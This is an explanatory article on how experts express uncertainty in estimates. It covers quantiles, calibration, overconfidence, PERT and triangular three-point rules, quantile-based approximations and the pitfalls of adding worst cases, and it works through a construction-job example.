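# How experts state confidence in their estimates: worst, likely and best cases, intervals and probability distributions

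## What it means for an expert to state confidence in an estimate

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking experts to estimate an unknown quantity and to express in numbers how unsure they are. Analysts use it when measurements are missing, too few or of the wrong kind, and it has a long history in nuclear engineering, food safety, climate science and economic forecasting. An expert here is whoever the analyst asks for a judgement, usually a specialist but sometimes an AI model.

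An estimate can mislead if it's given without its uncertainty. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), opens with two experts who both put an unknown proportion at 50%. A decision-maker given only that figure would not know that one expert is sure the true value is close to 50%, while the other thinks almost any value from 0 to 100% is about equally likely.

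Suppose a client asks an engineer how long a job will take, and the engineer answers 8 weeks at best, 12 most likely and 28 at worst. This is much more useful than "12 weeks" because it shows that the job could overrun by far more than it could finish early. But it still leaves out most of what the client needs. The client doesn't know whether 28 weeks is a hard limit or whether the engineer expects one job in twenty to run longer, or how probable it is that the job will be done within 12 weeks. The client also doesn't know whether the numbers describe this job or jobs of this kind, or how accurate the engineer's earlier estimates were.

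### A question with a definite answer

The engineer and the client first have to mean the same thing by "how long the job will take". *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Food Safety Authority, calls a quantity well defined if the people involved can agree on a study that would determine its value with certainty. The study does not have to be feasible. Nobody could weigh every inhabitant of the EU at one moment, but their mean body weight at that moment is still a definite number.

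The question "How long does a job like this take?" has no single true answer, because jobs like this take different times. It is also ambiguous, since "take" could mean working weeks or calendar weeks, and the count could start when the contract is signed or when work begins on the site. A better question is "How many calendar weeks will pass between the day the crew first enters this site and the day the client signs the acceptance form?" Someone will eventually be able to count those weeks, though the expert and the client should also agree on how to treat a cancellation. If the client wants to know about jobs in general, they can ask for a quantity that has one true value, such as the average duration of all the jobs the firm finishes next year.

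### Personal probability and quantiles

Once the question is settled, the engineer can assign probabilities to the possible answers. These are personal probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly she believes each answer is correct. They cannot be long-run frequencies, because this job will happen only once. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces the idea of personal probability to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to later work by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage.

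A choice between bets gives a stated probability a concrete meaning. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes a spinning wheel with part of its face coloured grey. The expert chooses between winning a prize if the wheel stops on grey and winning the same prize if the event in question occurs. The questioner changes the size of the grey area until the expert has no preference. If half the wheel is then grey, the expert's probability for the event is 50%.

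An expert's probability expresses her own judgment at the time she gives it. Benford and colleagues hold that there is no single "true" uncertainty about a question, so a colleague may properly give a different figure, and she may change her own after visiting the site. They also accept that someone with no evidence cannot give a probability. A deeper objection is that standard elicitation assumes one set of probabilities can capture what an expert knows. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* points out that foundational work in decision theory has shown this need not be true.

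Suppose that the engineer can do it, and that the client asks her how probable it is that the job will be done by this week or that. With invented figures, her answers might look like this:

| Weeks from start | Chance that the job ends in this span | Chance that it is done by the end of the span |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 to 14 | 40% | 50% |
| 14 to 18 | 25% | 75% |
| 18 to 22 | 15% | 90% |
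| 22 to 28 | 10% | 100% |

The last column gives points on the cumulative distribution, which assigns to each value the probability that the quantity will be no larger than that value. Reading the column in the other direction, from probability to weeks, gives quantiles. A quantile is the value that the quantity falls below with a given probability. Here the 50% quantile is 14 weeks and the 75% quantile is 18. If the probability is spread evenly within each span, the 5% quantile (also called the 5th percentile) is 9 weeks and the 95% quantile is 25.

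The client can therefore either name 14 weeks and ask for the probability, which is a fixed-value question, or name 50% and ask for the week, which is a fixed-probability question. An expert with perfectly consistent beliefs would give answers that fall on the same curve either way.

### Mean, median and mode

The engineer's "most likely" 12 weeks is a mode, the value around which probability is most densely packed. In the table that is the span from 10 to 14 weeks, with 12 in its middle. The median, which the job is equally likely to beat or to miss, is 14. The mean weights the middle of each span by its probability:

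9 × 0.10 + 12 × 0.40 + 16 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.15 + 25 × 0.10 = 15.2 weeks.

In a symmetric distribution with one peak, the mean, median and mode are equal. Hers has a long tail on the late side, so they differ. The tail shifts the mean most, because the mean depends on how late the late outcomes are as well as how probable they are. Extending the last span from 28 weeks to 48 raises the mean to 16.2 but leaves the median and mode unchanged.

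On these figures, the job has only a 30% chance of finishing within its "most likely" duration. A firm that plans ten such jobs at 12 weeks each will set aside 120 weeks of work but should expect to need 152.

People are not equally good at judging the mean, median and mode. In experiments that Dstl's guide reviews, participants looked at samples of numbers and estimated medians and modes fairly well, but when the sample was heavily skewed, their estimates of the mean shifted towards the median. This is a reason not to ask experts for means. The same guide suggests obtaining the median by asking the expert for the most likely value, to avoid confusion. For a skewed quantity this is a mistake, because it would record 12 weeks as the median when the engineer's median is 14.

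### Variation, disagreement and the feeling of being sure

So far "uncertainty" has meant one thing, the engineer's own uncertainty about this job. Three other things often go by the same name.

One source of uncertainty is natural variation. If the firm had records of several hundred nearly identical jobs, with durations scattered between 8 and 28 weeks, the engineer could know that pattern perfectly and still be unable to say how long the next job will take. Writers on risk call this aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for a dice game. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) notes that more data improve the estimate of the pattern but do not remove the variability. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. If the engineer's range is wide because she does not know whether there is rock under the site, a borehole would reduce her uncertainty. Benford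 and colleagues stress that the distinction matters for spending, because research can reduce ignorance but only a change in how the firm works can reduce the variation.

The distinction between aleatoric uncertainty (chance) and epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge) is less firm than the names suggest. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that it marks where the analyst chose to stop refining the model and is not a property of the world. Rain delays are pure chance in an estimate made six months ahead, but partly a matter of knowledge for someone who has tomorrow's forecast. The two terms are popular in machine learning, where *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) found discussions of them incoherent.

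For a single job, the engineer can use one personal probability to cover both chance delays and uncertainty about how fast crews work. *It's all in your head* (2026) also takes this view. The distinction between the two matters when the client has fifty jobs. Chance delays then largely average out, but a mistaken belief about how fast crews work affects all fifty.

Disagreement between experts is something else again. Suppose that a second engineer gives a distribution of the same shape, shifted six weeks later. If an analyst averages the distributions of $N$ experts, the variance (the mean squared distance from the average) splits into two parts:

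$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of expert $i$'s distribution, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means. The first part is the experts' average uncertainty and the second is their disagreement. If we represent each span in the table by its midpoint, each engineer has a variance of about 21, which would remain even if they agreed completely, and their disagreement adds 9.

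*Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (Vansteenberghe, 2024) applies this split to the European Central Bank's quarterly survey, in which about 60 forecasters assign probabilities to ranges of future inflation. The forecasters' own uncertainty makes up 73% of the total variance, so measuring only how far apart their central forecasts lie would miss most of it. The two parts can also change separately. When expected inflation fell further below the bank's 2% target, the central forecasts moved slightly further apart, but each forecaster remained about as sure as before.

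Agreement among forecasters can even be a bad sign. In the model in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), forecasters who all rely on old information converge on the same long-run average while each one's uncertainty grows. Even when agreement goes with smaller errors, it may not reflect better forecasting. In *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a council of AI advisers forecast returns with a mean error of 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of cases where they disagreed least and 21.05 in the quarter where they disagreed most. A forecast of no change had similar errors in the same cases, 9.89 and 21.15 points, so much of the gap arose because prices later moved less in the cases where the advisers agreed.

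Experts can also say how sure they feel without attaching a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a formal scale for this. Its authors grade their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high" according to the evidence and the scientific agreement, and use separate terms, such as "likely", for ranges of probability. Some authors treat the two scales as interchangeable. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of IPCC experts found that the same likelihood word suggested a wider range of probabilities when paired with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". A confidence grade describes the basis for an estimate and can't be converted into a number of weeks. More evidence need not raise confidence either. If a survey turns up an unmapped gas main, the engineer has more evidence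 but should give a wider range.

### Calibration and three kinds of overconfidence

A single outcome can rarely show that an expert's personal probability was wrong. If a job overruns to 27 weeks, that does not refute someone who gave it a small chance. Over many judgements, however, analysts can check calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the ranges an expert calls 90% certain, about 90% should contain the true value. The share that do is the hit rate. An expert could secure a high hit rate by answering "between 1 and 200 weeks" every time, so analysts also look at informativeness, meaning how narrow or concentrated the stated ranges are. Scoring formulas combine calibration and informativeness. Overprecision is the habit of stating ranges that are too narrow for one's actual accuracy.

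In everyday speech, "overconfidence" covers overprecision, which is being too sure of an estimate, as well as two other failings. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes the three using a ten-question quiz. A student who believes he got five answers right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who believes she came top when half the class did better has overplaced herself. Students who are 90% sure that they scored below five are overprecise if 20% of them scored above five.

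These errors do not tend to occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes each. On the hard quizzes, the students averaged 0.71 correct answers but believed they had 1.50. On the easy ones, they averaged 8.86 and believed they had 8.64, a slight underestimate. But they tended to think they had done worse than others on hard quizzes and better on easy ones. Moore and Healy explain both patterns by arguing that people know their own performance only roughly and other people's even less, so they pull both guesses towards what they had expected beforehand. Their theory explains little about when overprecision should appear.

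Overestimation would mean that the engineer believes her crew is faster than it is, and she would correct it by moving her whole range later. She would correct overprecision by widening the range. She could be both pessimistic about the crew and overprecise, for instance if she said she was 90% sure a job would take 26 to 28 weeks when jobs like it usually take 15.

### Points, an interval or a whole distribution

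Her original answer was a three-point estimate: a low, a central and a high value. It shows where she expects the result to fall, roughly how far it could vary, and in which direction it could vary more. But without probabilities, nobody can check it. If the job takes 30 weeks, she can say that by "worst" she meant the worst within reason.

A credible interval is a range with a stated probability of containing the truth, such as "between 9 and 25 weeks, with 90% probability". Once the outcomes for enough such intervals are known, the client can check how often the intervals were right. However, the expert has to mean the stated probability literally. O'Hagan asked people on his courses to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow, a trip of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time that they were 95% sure not to exceed, while others first gave a time that they were "almost sure" not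 to exceed. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% bound may take this to mean only "very likely".

The client cannot tell from even a well-judged interval whether 12 weeks is more probable than 22, or how the remaining 10% divides between finishing early and finishing late. An elicited distribution, like the one in the table, shows both. If a penalty clause starts at 20 weeks, the client can read off a 17.5% chance of paying the penalty. The client could not get this figure from the three points or the interval.

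The analyst supplies some of that detail. The engineer gave a handful of probabilities, and the 17.5% depends on the analyst's assumption that probability is spread evenly between 18 and 22 weeks. Such assumptions cause the most trouble at the ends of the distribution. Vansteenberghe notes that in 2022 and 2023, forecasters in the European survey put so much probability into its open-ended top range that their measured uncertainty partly depended on the upper limit he chose for that range.

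## Worst case, most likely and best case as three points

Anyone who has planned a job can give a best case, a likely case and a worst case without having quantiles explained first. But none of the three terms has a fixed meaning, so the engineer's 8, 12 and 28 weeks could reflect several quite different beliefs about the job, depending on how she understood the question.

### What the words can mean

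An engineer who says a job will take "28 weeks at worst" probably means the longest time she finds plausible, not the longest possible. A flood, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy could delay almost any job for years, and an estimate that allowed for all of them would be too large to be useful. But only she knows how unlikely an outcome must be before she ignores it. One engineer may ignore anything less likely than one in five and another anything less likely than one in a hundred, and both may say "28 weeks".

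The client can remove this doubt by naming a probability. If the job has a 1-in-20 chance of taking longer than 28 weeks, then 28 weeks is the 95% quantile, and the matching "best" is the 5% quantile. With a 1-in-10 chance at each end, the two numbers are the 90% and 10% quantiles. eCampusOntario's *Advanced Scheduling Techniques*, a textbook chapter, describes the 1-in-20 reading as common practice, because absolute limits are extremely difficult to estimate from past records.

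"At worst" can also refer to a scenario, such as "28 weeks if we hit rock". This is useful to a client who can pay for a borehole to check for rock, but it doesn't give the chance that the job will take more than 28 weeks. That depends on how likely rock is and how long a job with rock takes, which could be more or less than 28 weeks. If rock has a 10% chance, the engineer's median for a job with rock is 28 weeks, and jobs without rock never take that long, then the chance of exceeding 28 weeks is 5%. If rock has a 40% chance, it is 20%.

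"Most likely" is ambiguous too. Strictly it means the mode, but an engineer may give her median or the average of the jobs she remembers. In the distribution she gave earlier, the mode was 12 weeks, the median 14 weeks and the mean 15.2 weeks.

"Low" and "high" are safer labels than "worst" and "best", because which end is worst depends on the quantity. The worst case is the highest value for a cost or duration, but the lowest for a benefit such as revenue or crop yield. An analyst who copies every "worst" into a column headed "maximum" will therefore record the lowest revenue as the highest. Some quantities, such as rainfall for a farmer, are bad at both extremes.

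### Where the method came from

The US Navy made three-point estimates popular. In January 1958 its Special Projects Office, which was developing the Polaris submarine-launched missile, began a project called PERT, for Program Evaluation Research Task (later Program Evaluation and Review Technique), with the consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton and the missile's builder, Lockheed. Until then the office's progress charts had rated parts of the programme as "in good shape" or as having a "minor weakness", and some delays had gone unnoticed. The office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) reports that engineers on the programme said they could only estimate development work realistically by giving a range of times. The office thought its plan might need more than 5,000 events, so the questions about each one had to be quick to answer.

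For every activity, an engineer gave the shortest possible time $a$, the most likely time $m$ and the longest possible time $b$. PERT converts these into a mean and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance):

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{b - a}{6}$$

For the engineer's job, the mean is (8 + 48 + 28)/6 = 14 weeks and the standard deviation is 20/6 = 3.3 weeks. The planner then adds the means and the variances of activities that follow one another, and treats the total as normally distributed. Ten such jobs in a row would have a mean of 140 weeks, a standard deviation of 10.5 weeks, and about a 3% chance of taking more than 160 weeks. The calculation assumes that the jobs' delays are independent, so it doesn't account for any mistaken belief that affects all ten.

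The two formulas have a weaker basis than their long use suggests. PERT assumes that durations follow a beta distribution, a family of curves that run between two fixed limits and can lean towards either one. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 16*, quote Charles Clark of the PERT team as saying he had no information about how activity times are distributed. He chose the beta more or less arbitrarily. One sixth of the range seemed a suitable standard deviation, and the formula for the mean was an approximation chosen to go with it. In 1962 Frank Grubbs showed that the two formulas are both exact for only three beta distributions.

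Today's simulation software often uses a complete curve known as the PERT-beta distribution. It keeps PERT's mean and sets the curve's two shape parameters from the three points:

$$\alpha = 1 + 4\,\frac{m - a}{b - a}, \qquad \beta = 1 + 4\,\frac{b - m}{b - a}$$

The probability density at $x$ is proportional to $(x-a)^{\alpha-1}(b-x)^{\beta-1}$. For the engineer's estimate, $\alpha$ is 1.8 and $\beta$ is 4.2, which gives a mean of 14 weeks and a standard deviation of 3.5 weeks, slightly more than the standard deviation the original formula gives.

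The triangular distribution is the simpler alternative. Its density rises in a straight line from $a$ to a peak at $m$ and falls in a straight line to $b$:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{a + m + b}{3}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{a^2 + m^2 + b^2 - am - ab - mb}{18}$$

On behalf of NASA, the US space agency, Greenberg's *A Step-Wise Approach to Elicit Triangular Distributions* (2013) taught cost analysts to build triangular distributions from experts' answers. The engineer's triangle has a mean of 16 weeks and a standard deviation of 4.3. Its mean is higher than PERT's because it gives the 28 as much weight as the 12. If a penalty clause starts at 20 weeks, the chance of paying the penalty is 20% under the triangle and 6% under the PERT-beta curve. Both use 8 and 28 as limits and 12 as the mode, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

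### The same numbers read as quantiles

Other rules start from quantiles. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, took a formula for the mean that Egon Pearson and John Tukey had published in 1965 and turned it into a small distribution of its own. This "extended Pearson-Tukey" rule replaces the expert's whole distribution with three values, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and gives them probabilities of 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. If the engineer's numbers are those quantiles, then

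$$\text{mean} = 0.185 \times 8 + 0.63 \times 12 + 0.185 \times 28 = 14.2 \text{ weeks}$$

and the standard deviation is 6.7 weeks.

The "extended Swanson-Megill" rule assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, trace these probabilities to an internal Exxon memo that Roy Swanson wrote in 1972. The oil and gas industry still uses them heavily. It also uses 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for the same quantiles, and companies tend to commit to one set or the other. For the engineer's numbers, Swanson's probabilities give a mean of 15.6 weeks and a standard deviation of 8.3, while the other set gives 15.0 and 7.7.

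The table also includes a triangle that keeps its peak at 12 weeks but extends beyond 8 and 28, with 5% of the probability below 8 weeks and 5% above 28.

| What 8, 12 and 28 weeks stand for | Rule | Mean (weeks) | Standard deviation (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit, mode, upper limit | PERT formulas | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| Lower limit, mode, upper limit | Triangle | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| 5% quantile, mode, 95% quantile | Stretched triangle | 16.8 | 6.1 |
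| 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | Extended Pearson-Tukey | 14.2 | 6.7 |
| 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | Extended Swanson-Megill | 15.6 | 8.3 |

The same three numbers are therefore compatible with very different amounts of uncertainty. The largest standard deviation is two and a half times the smallest. PERT and extended Pearson-Tukey give almost the same mean, but the chance that ten jobs in a row will need more than 160 weeks is 3% under PERT and 20% under extended Pearson-Tukey. The mean also depends on whether the middle number is read as the mode or the median. With 8 and 28 as the 5% and 95% quantiles, the mean is 16.8 weeks if 12 is the mode and 14.2 weeks if it is the median.

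If "worst" meant only "the worst that is plausible", no row of the table is correct. The analyst still has to choose one, and that choice may affect the result more than anything the engineer knows about the site.

Another error is to add up worst cases, which can overstate the total. Ten jobs with a worst case of 28 weeks each add up to 280 weeks. But if each job has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding 28 weeks and the jobs are independent, the total that has a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded is only about 177 weeks, because ten jobs are very unlikely to go badly at once. The decision of whether the client should plan for the worst case at all is covered in a later section.

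### How accurate the rules are when the points are right

Keefer and Bodily tested the rules on 78 beta distributions, some symmetrical and some very lopsided. They knew each distribution exactly, so they could supply every rule with perfectly accurate points and compare the resulting mean and variance with the true ones. These were the average errors, ignoring their direction:

| Rule | Points used | Error in the mean | Error in the variance |
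|---|---|---|---|
| PERT formulas | Limits and mode | 41.7% | 549% |
| Triangle | Limits and mode | 95.5% | 1,040% |
| Stretched triangle | 5% and 95% quantiles, mode | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles | 0.02% | 0.46% |
| Extended Swanson-Megill | 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | 0.05% | 2.7% |

Extended Pearson-Tukey's largest error in the mean was 0.07%, while PERT's was 451%, on the most lopsided curve in the set. Rescaled to run from 8 to 28 weeks, that curve describes a job that nearly always finishes before week 10, with a mean of 8.6 weeks and a standard deviation of less than half a week. PERT gives it a mean of 11.6 weeks and a standard deviation of 3.3, and the triangle gives a mean of 14.8. Both rules overestimate the mean because they give the upper limit of 28 weeks a fixed weight. That limit is correct, but the job is so unlikely to take anywhere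 near that long that it should hardly affect the estimate.

The main problem is absolute limits, not the triangular shape, since the stretched triangle did quite well. Keefer and Bodily also tested a triangle with the 5% and 95% quantiles as its corners, and it understated the variance by more than half every time. Someone who asks for 1-in-20 figures and then types them into software as "minimum" and "maximum" makes this mistake.

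Rodgers's master's thesis, *Judgment Estimates of the Moments of Hypothetical Performance Time Distributions* (1965), shows why quantiles work better than absolute limits. Rodgers measured how many standard deviations separate the two ends of differently shaped distributions. A flat distribution is 3.5 standard deviations wide, a triangle between 4.2 and 4.9, and PERT's beta about 6, while a normal curve has no ends. Between the 5% and 95% quantiles, however, all the shapes he compared span 3.1 to 3.4 standard deviations. So if the engineer's 20-week range runs between absolute limits, its standard deviation could be from 3.3 to 5.8 weeks, depending on which of the shapes with limits applies. If the range runs between the 5% and 95% quantiles, the standard deviation is between 6.0 and 6.4 weeks for every shape he compared, so the analyst hardly needs to know the shape.

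Criticism of PERT on these grounds dates back to at least the 1960s. MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, analysed the errors that the beta assumption could introduce. Perry and Greig (1975), in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT and Decision Analysis*, objected that there was no prior reason to assume a beta distribution, and offered formulas that depend much less on the distribution's shape. Keefer and Verdini (1993), in *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters*, still recommended replacing the formulas "currently being taught and used" with ones that were several orders of magnitude more accurate on beta distributions.

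A test on 78 smooth, single-peaked curves might make the quantile rules look more accurate than they are, so Hammond and Bickel tried about 2,800 distribution shapes. Extended Pearson-Tukey was still generally the best of the simple rules. On single-peaked beta curves, its average error in the variance was 1.1%, compared with 7.8% for extended Swanson-Megill and 20% for the oil industry's other set of weights. None of the rules worked for U-shaped distributions, which concentrate probability at both ends. An estimate for a job could have this shape if the job depended on a permit that the council will either grant at once or delay for half a year.

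In *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions*, Khan, Bickel and Hammond (2023) compared these two popular distributions with others that have the same limits and mode. They found significant errors in both, and better fits from distributions built on the median.

The quantile rules also become less accurate as the tail gets longer, which matters for the engineer because her worst case is four times as far from the middle as her best case. Keefer and Bodily tested the rules on lognormal distributions, which have a long tail on the high side. Both rules did well when the skew was moderate but badly understated the variance when it was strong. Keefer and Bodily call it imprudent to use any three-point rule on such strongly skewed distributions.

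A lognormal curve can be shifted so that 8, 12 and 28 weeks are its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Its standard deviation is then 7.7 weeks, while extended Pearson-Tukey gives 6.7. If the three numbers are instead the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, the curve's standard deviation is 14.3 weeks, while extended Swanson-Megill gives 8.3. The means differ by less than a week in both cases. For a distribution this lopsided, the spread depends heavily on what happens beyond 28 weeks, which the engineer hasn't described. The analyst would need more points from her and a more flexible curve to fit to them.

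Three points are also a poor guide to the chance of missing a particular deadline. Extended Pearson-Tukey assigns a probability of 0.185 to 28 weeks and none to any value between 12 and 28. Taken literally, it gives the same 18.5% chance of exceeding 13 weeks as of exceeding 27. Keefer and Bodily advise asking for more points when a decision depends on one critical value, as it would with a penalty clause at 20 weeks.

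### What people give when asked for limits

All these comparisons assume that the expert supplies the right points. Rodgers tested whether people can do this. He showed 100 people lists of past times for three small tasks that together made up one activity. A quarter of them had PERT training, a quarter had a background in statistics, and the rest had neither. They estimated the activity's most likely duration, its end points, its 5% points (the 5% and 95% quantiles) and its 10% points. Rodgers calculated a mean and a variance from each set of answers, using a divisor of 6 for the end points, 3.2 for the 5% points and 2.7 for the 10% points.

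The true variance was 5.29. The end points gave an average of about 2.5, less than half of that, while the 5% points gave about 4.3 and the 10% points about 3. The figure from the end points was low because the participants' "shortest possible" and "longest possible" times were too close together. The formula did not cause the error, since Rodgers had made the tasks' distributions about six standard deviations wide, as PERT assumes. The calculated means did not differ between the three methods.

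Keefer and Bodily found huge errors in a test where most distributions were narrow compared with their limits, so PERT usually made the variance too large. But real people state limits well inside the true ones, which leads PERT to make the variance too small. Baker and Trietsch likewise describe PERT's variance formula as highly optimistic in practice. The risk for planners is therefore a schedule that looks too certain, and errors near 549% are unlikely.

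### Are plain words enough?

The main argument for asking in plain words is that it saves time. A plan may contain hundreds of activities, and the people who understand them are busy. Three questions take a minute each, and the answers still show the direction of the risk. Keefer and Bodily mention a common defence of the triangular distribution, that the analyst knows too little about the true distribution for a more refined method to help. Rodgers' results give this some support where only the mean matters, since his participants' end points produced as good a mean as their quantiles did.

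Nobody can check a worst case that has no probability attached. Suppose the engineer gives a worst case for each of 40 jobs, and 8 of them run past it. If each worst case was meant to have a 1-in-20 chance of being exceeded, about 2 jobs should have run over. The chance of 8 or more is below one in a thousand if the jobs are independent, so the client would have good grounds for widening the engineer's next range. The middle number is also hard to check unless the engineer says what it is, because about 20 of the 40 jobs should finish within it if it is a median, but a mode doesn't determine how many should.

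In *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation*, the 1959 article that presented PERT, Malcolm and colleagues reported that practitioners feared biased estimates, and they recommended a programme to calibrate the estimators. As far as Baker and Trietsch know, nobody ever followed that recommendation. Vague wording gives everyone an excuse for not checking, but it doesn't fully explain the failure to do so, because a firm could at least have compared its calculated means with the actual durations.

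I think the objection wins wherever the spread matters, mainly because the remedy is so cheap.

The client can keep the three questions and add a probability to each: a duration the job has a 1-in-20 chance of beating, one it is equally likely to beat or exceed, and one it has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding. In Rodgers' experiment, asking for 5% points instead of end points raised the calculated variance from less than half to about four fifths of the true figure. Keefer and Bodily consider the 5% and 95% quantiles somewhat harder to judge than the 10% and 90% ones, which would favour Swanson's weights, but Rodgers' participants did better with the 5% points. That was one experiment with artificial data, so it is still unclear which pair of quantiles is better to ask for. Asking the three questions without probabilities is good enough for a first pass through a long plan, to find the few activities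 that deserve the more careful questions.

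## Intervals and the probability that they contain the truth

The engineer's bounds of 8 and 28 weeks become a credible interval only when she says how sure she is that they contain the true duration. Bounds and a credible interval look the same when written down, and analysts easily confuse them.

This happens in a method used by Fisheries and Oceans Canada and described in *Implementing a Three-step Expert-elicitation Approach to Inform Ecological Decision-making* (Lamothe, 2026). Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a best guess and a highest plausible value, with no stated probability. Lamothe takes the outer values to mean that the truth is "highly unlikely" to lie beyond them, but also treats them as hard bounds and fits a PERT-beta curve, which gives no probability to anything outside them. Lamothe's version of the curve is slightly more concentrated around the best guess than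 the usual one. Fitted to the engineer's 8, 12 and 28 weeks, it puts 90% of the probability between 9.3 and 19.6 weeks. If the engineer meant that there was a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding 28 weeks, the curve instead gives that chance to exceeding 19.6 weeks, more than eight weeks earlier.

Lamothe's experts also face a harder question than the engineer's, because the quantity they estimate is itself a probability. For example, they estimated the probability that a creek had enough suitable habitat for 5,000 Eastern Sand Darters, a small fish. Nobody can later observe the true value of such a probability, so a hit rate can't be used to check whether the experts' ranges were too narrow.

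### Adding ranges

Interval arithmetic is the standard way of calculating with bounds. To add two ranges, the analyst adds the lower ends and then the upper ends, so ten jobs that each take 8 to 28 weeks take 80 to 280 weeks in total. If 8 and 28 are true limits, the total is certain to fall in this range, even if the jobs' durations are related. But the range is often much too wide to be useful, and it doesn't show how probable the values inside it are. Interval arithmetic also treats a quantity that appears twice as if it were two separate quantities. Subtracting a job's duration from itself, for example, gives a range of −20 to 20 weeks instead of zero.

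The serious mistake is to add quantiles in the same way. Suppose that ten jobs are independent and that each has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each job's 95% quantile lies $1.645\sigma$ above its mean, so adding up the ten quantiles leaves a margin of $16.45\sigma$ above the mean of the total. But when jobs are independent, it is their variances that add, so the total has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{10}\,\sigma$, and its 95% quantile needs a margin of $5.2\sigma$. For $n$ jobs, the ratio of the two margins is

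$$\frac{n \times 1.645\,\sigma}{1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}$$

The client sets aside about 3.2 times the margin needed for ten jobs, and ten times the margin needed for a hundred. The chance of exceeding the summed figure for ten jobs is about one in ten million, rather than one in twenty.

The excess is larger for a lopsided estimate like the engineer's. If her three numbers are the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, someone who adds up ten worst cases reserves 138 weeks above the mean total, nearly four times the 35 that would be enough.

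All of this assumes that the jobs are independent. If one cause, such as a slow crew, delays all ten jobs together, the quantiles do add up and 280 weeks is right. Even a correlation of 0.2 between each pair of normally distributed jobs reduces the ratio of the margins from 3.2 to 1.9.

Adding quantiles can even be too optimistic. Suppose each of ten jobs takes exactly 12 weeks, except for a 4% chance that a flood makes it take 52. The 95% quantile of each job is 12 weeks, because there is a 96% chance that no flood delays it. The ten quantiles add up to 120 weeks, but if the floods strike independently, there is about a one in three chance that at least one job is flooded and the total exceeds 120 weeks. Before combining any ranges, the client needs to ask the engineer what could delay several jobs at once and what rare events she left out.

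### Three ways to ask for a range

In a fixed-probability question, the client might ask the engineer for a duration that the job has a 1-in-10 chance of beating, and another that it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The two answers form an 80% interval. Asking for "a range that you are 80% sure contains the true duration" is quicker, but people answer it differently. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people were more overprecise when they gave a single 80% range than when they gave the two 90% bounds separately. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) had one group give both ends of a range and two other groups give one end each, and the ends from the separate groups were further apart. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, suggest that splitting the task reduces the mental effort.

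The probability that the client asks for also affects whether the intervals are too narrow or too wide. In experiments by Budescu and Du (2007), 90% intervals were too narrow, 50% intervals were too wide, and 70% intervals were about right.

A fixed-value question, in which the client names the duration, suits cases where one value matters, as with a penalty clause. For a fuller picture, the client can name several durations and check that the expert's probabilities never fall as the durations get longer. But he must choose the durations before he knows her opinion. If he asks about 30, 40 and 50 weeks and she answers 97%, 99% and 100%, he learns almost nothing about the middle of her distribution. His choices may also suggest to her what a normal duration is.

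The four-step question combines the two forms. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested it on epidemiologists and ecologists. For the engineer's job it would go like this:

1. Realistically, what is the shortest time the job could take? (8 weeks)
2. Realistically, what is the longest? (28 weeks)
3. What is your best guess? (12 weeks)
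4. How confident are you that the true duration will fall between your shortest and longest times? (60%)

The first two answers are bounds with no probability attached, as in Lamothe's method. The fourth turns them into a credible interval. The expert never has to search for the range that matches a probability someone else has chosen, but the probability then differs from expert to expert. If one engineer is 60% sure of her range and another is 95% sure of his, the analyst must convert both ranges to the same probability before comparing or combining them.

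### From 60% to 80%

A common method, which Hemming and colleagues set out in 2018, stretches the range in proportion to the confidence. If $B$ is the best guess, $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper bounds, $C$ is the stated confidence and $S$ is the confidence that the analyst wants, then

$$\text{new lower} = B - (B - L)\,\frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{new upper} = B + (U - B)\,\frac{S}{C}$$

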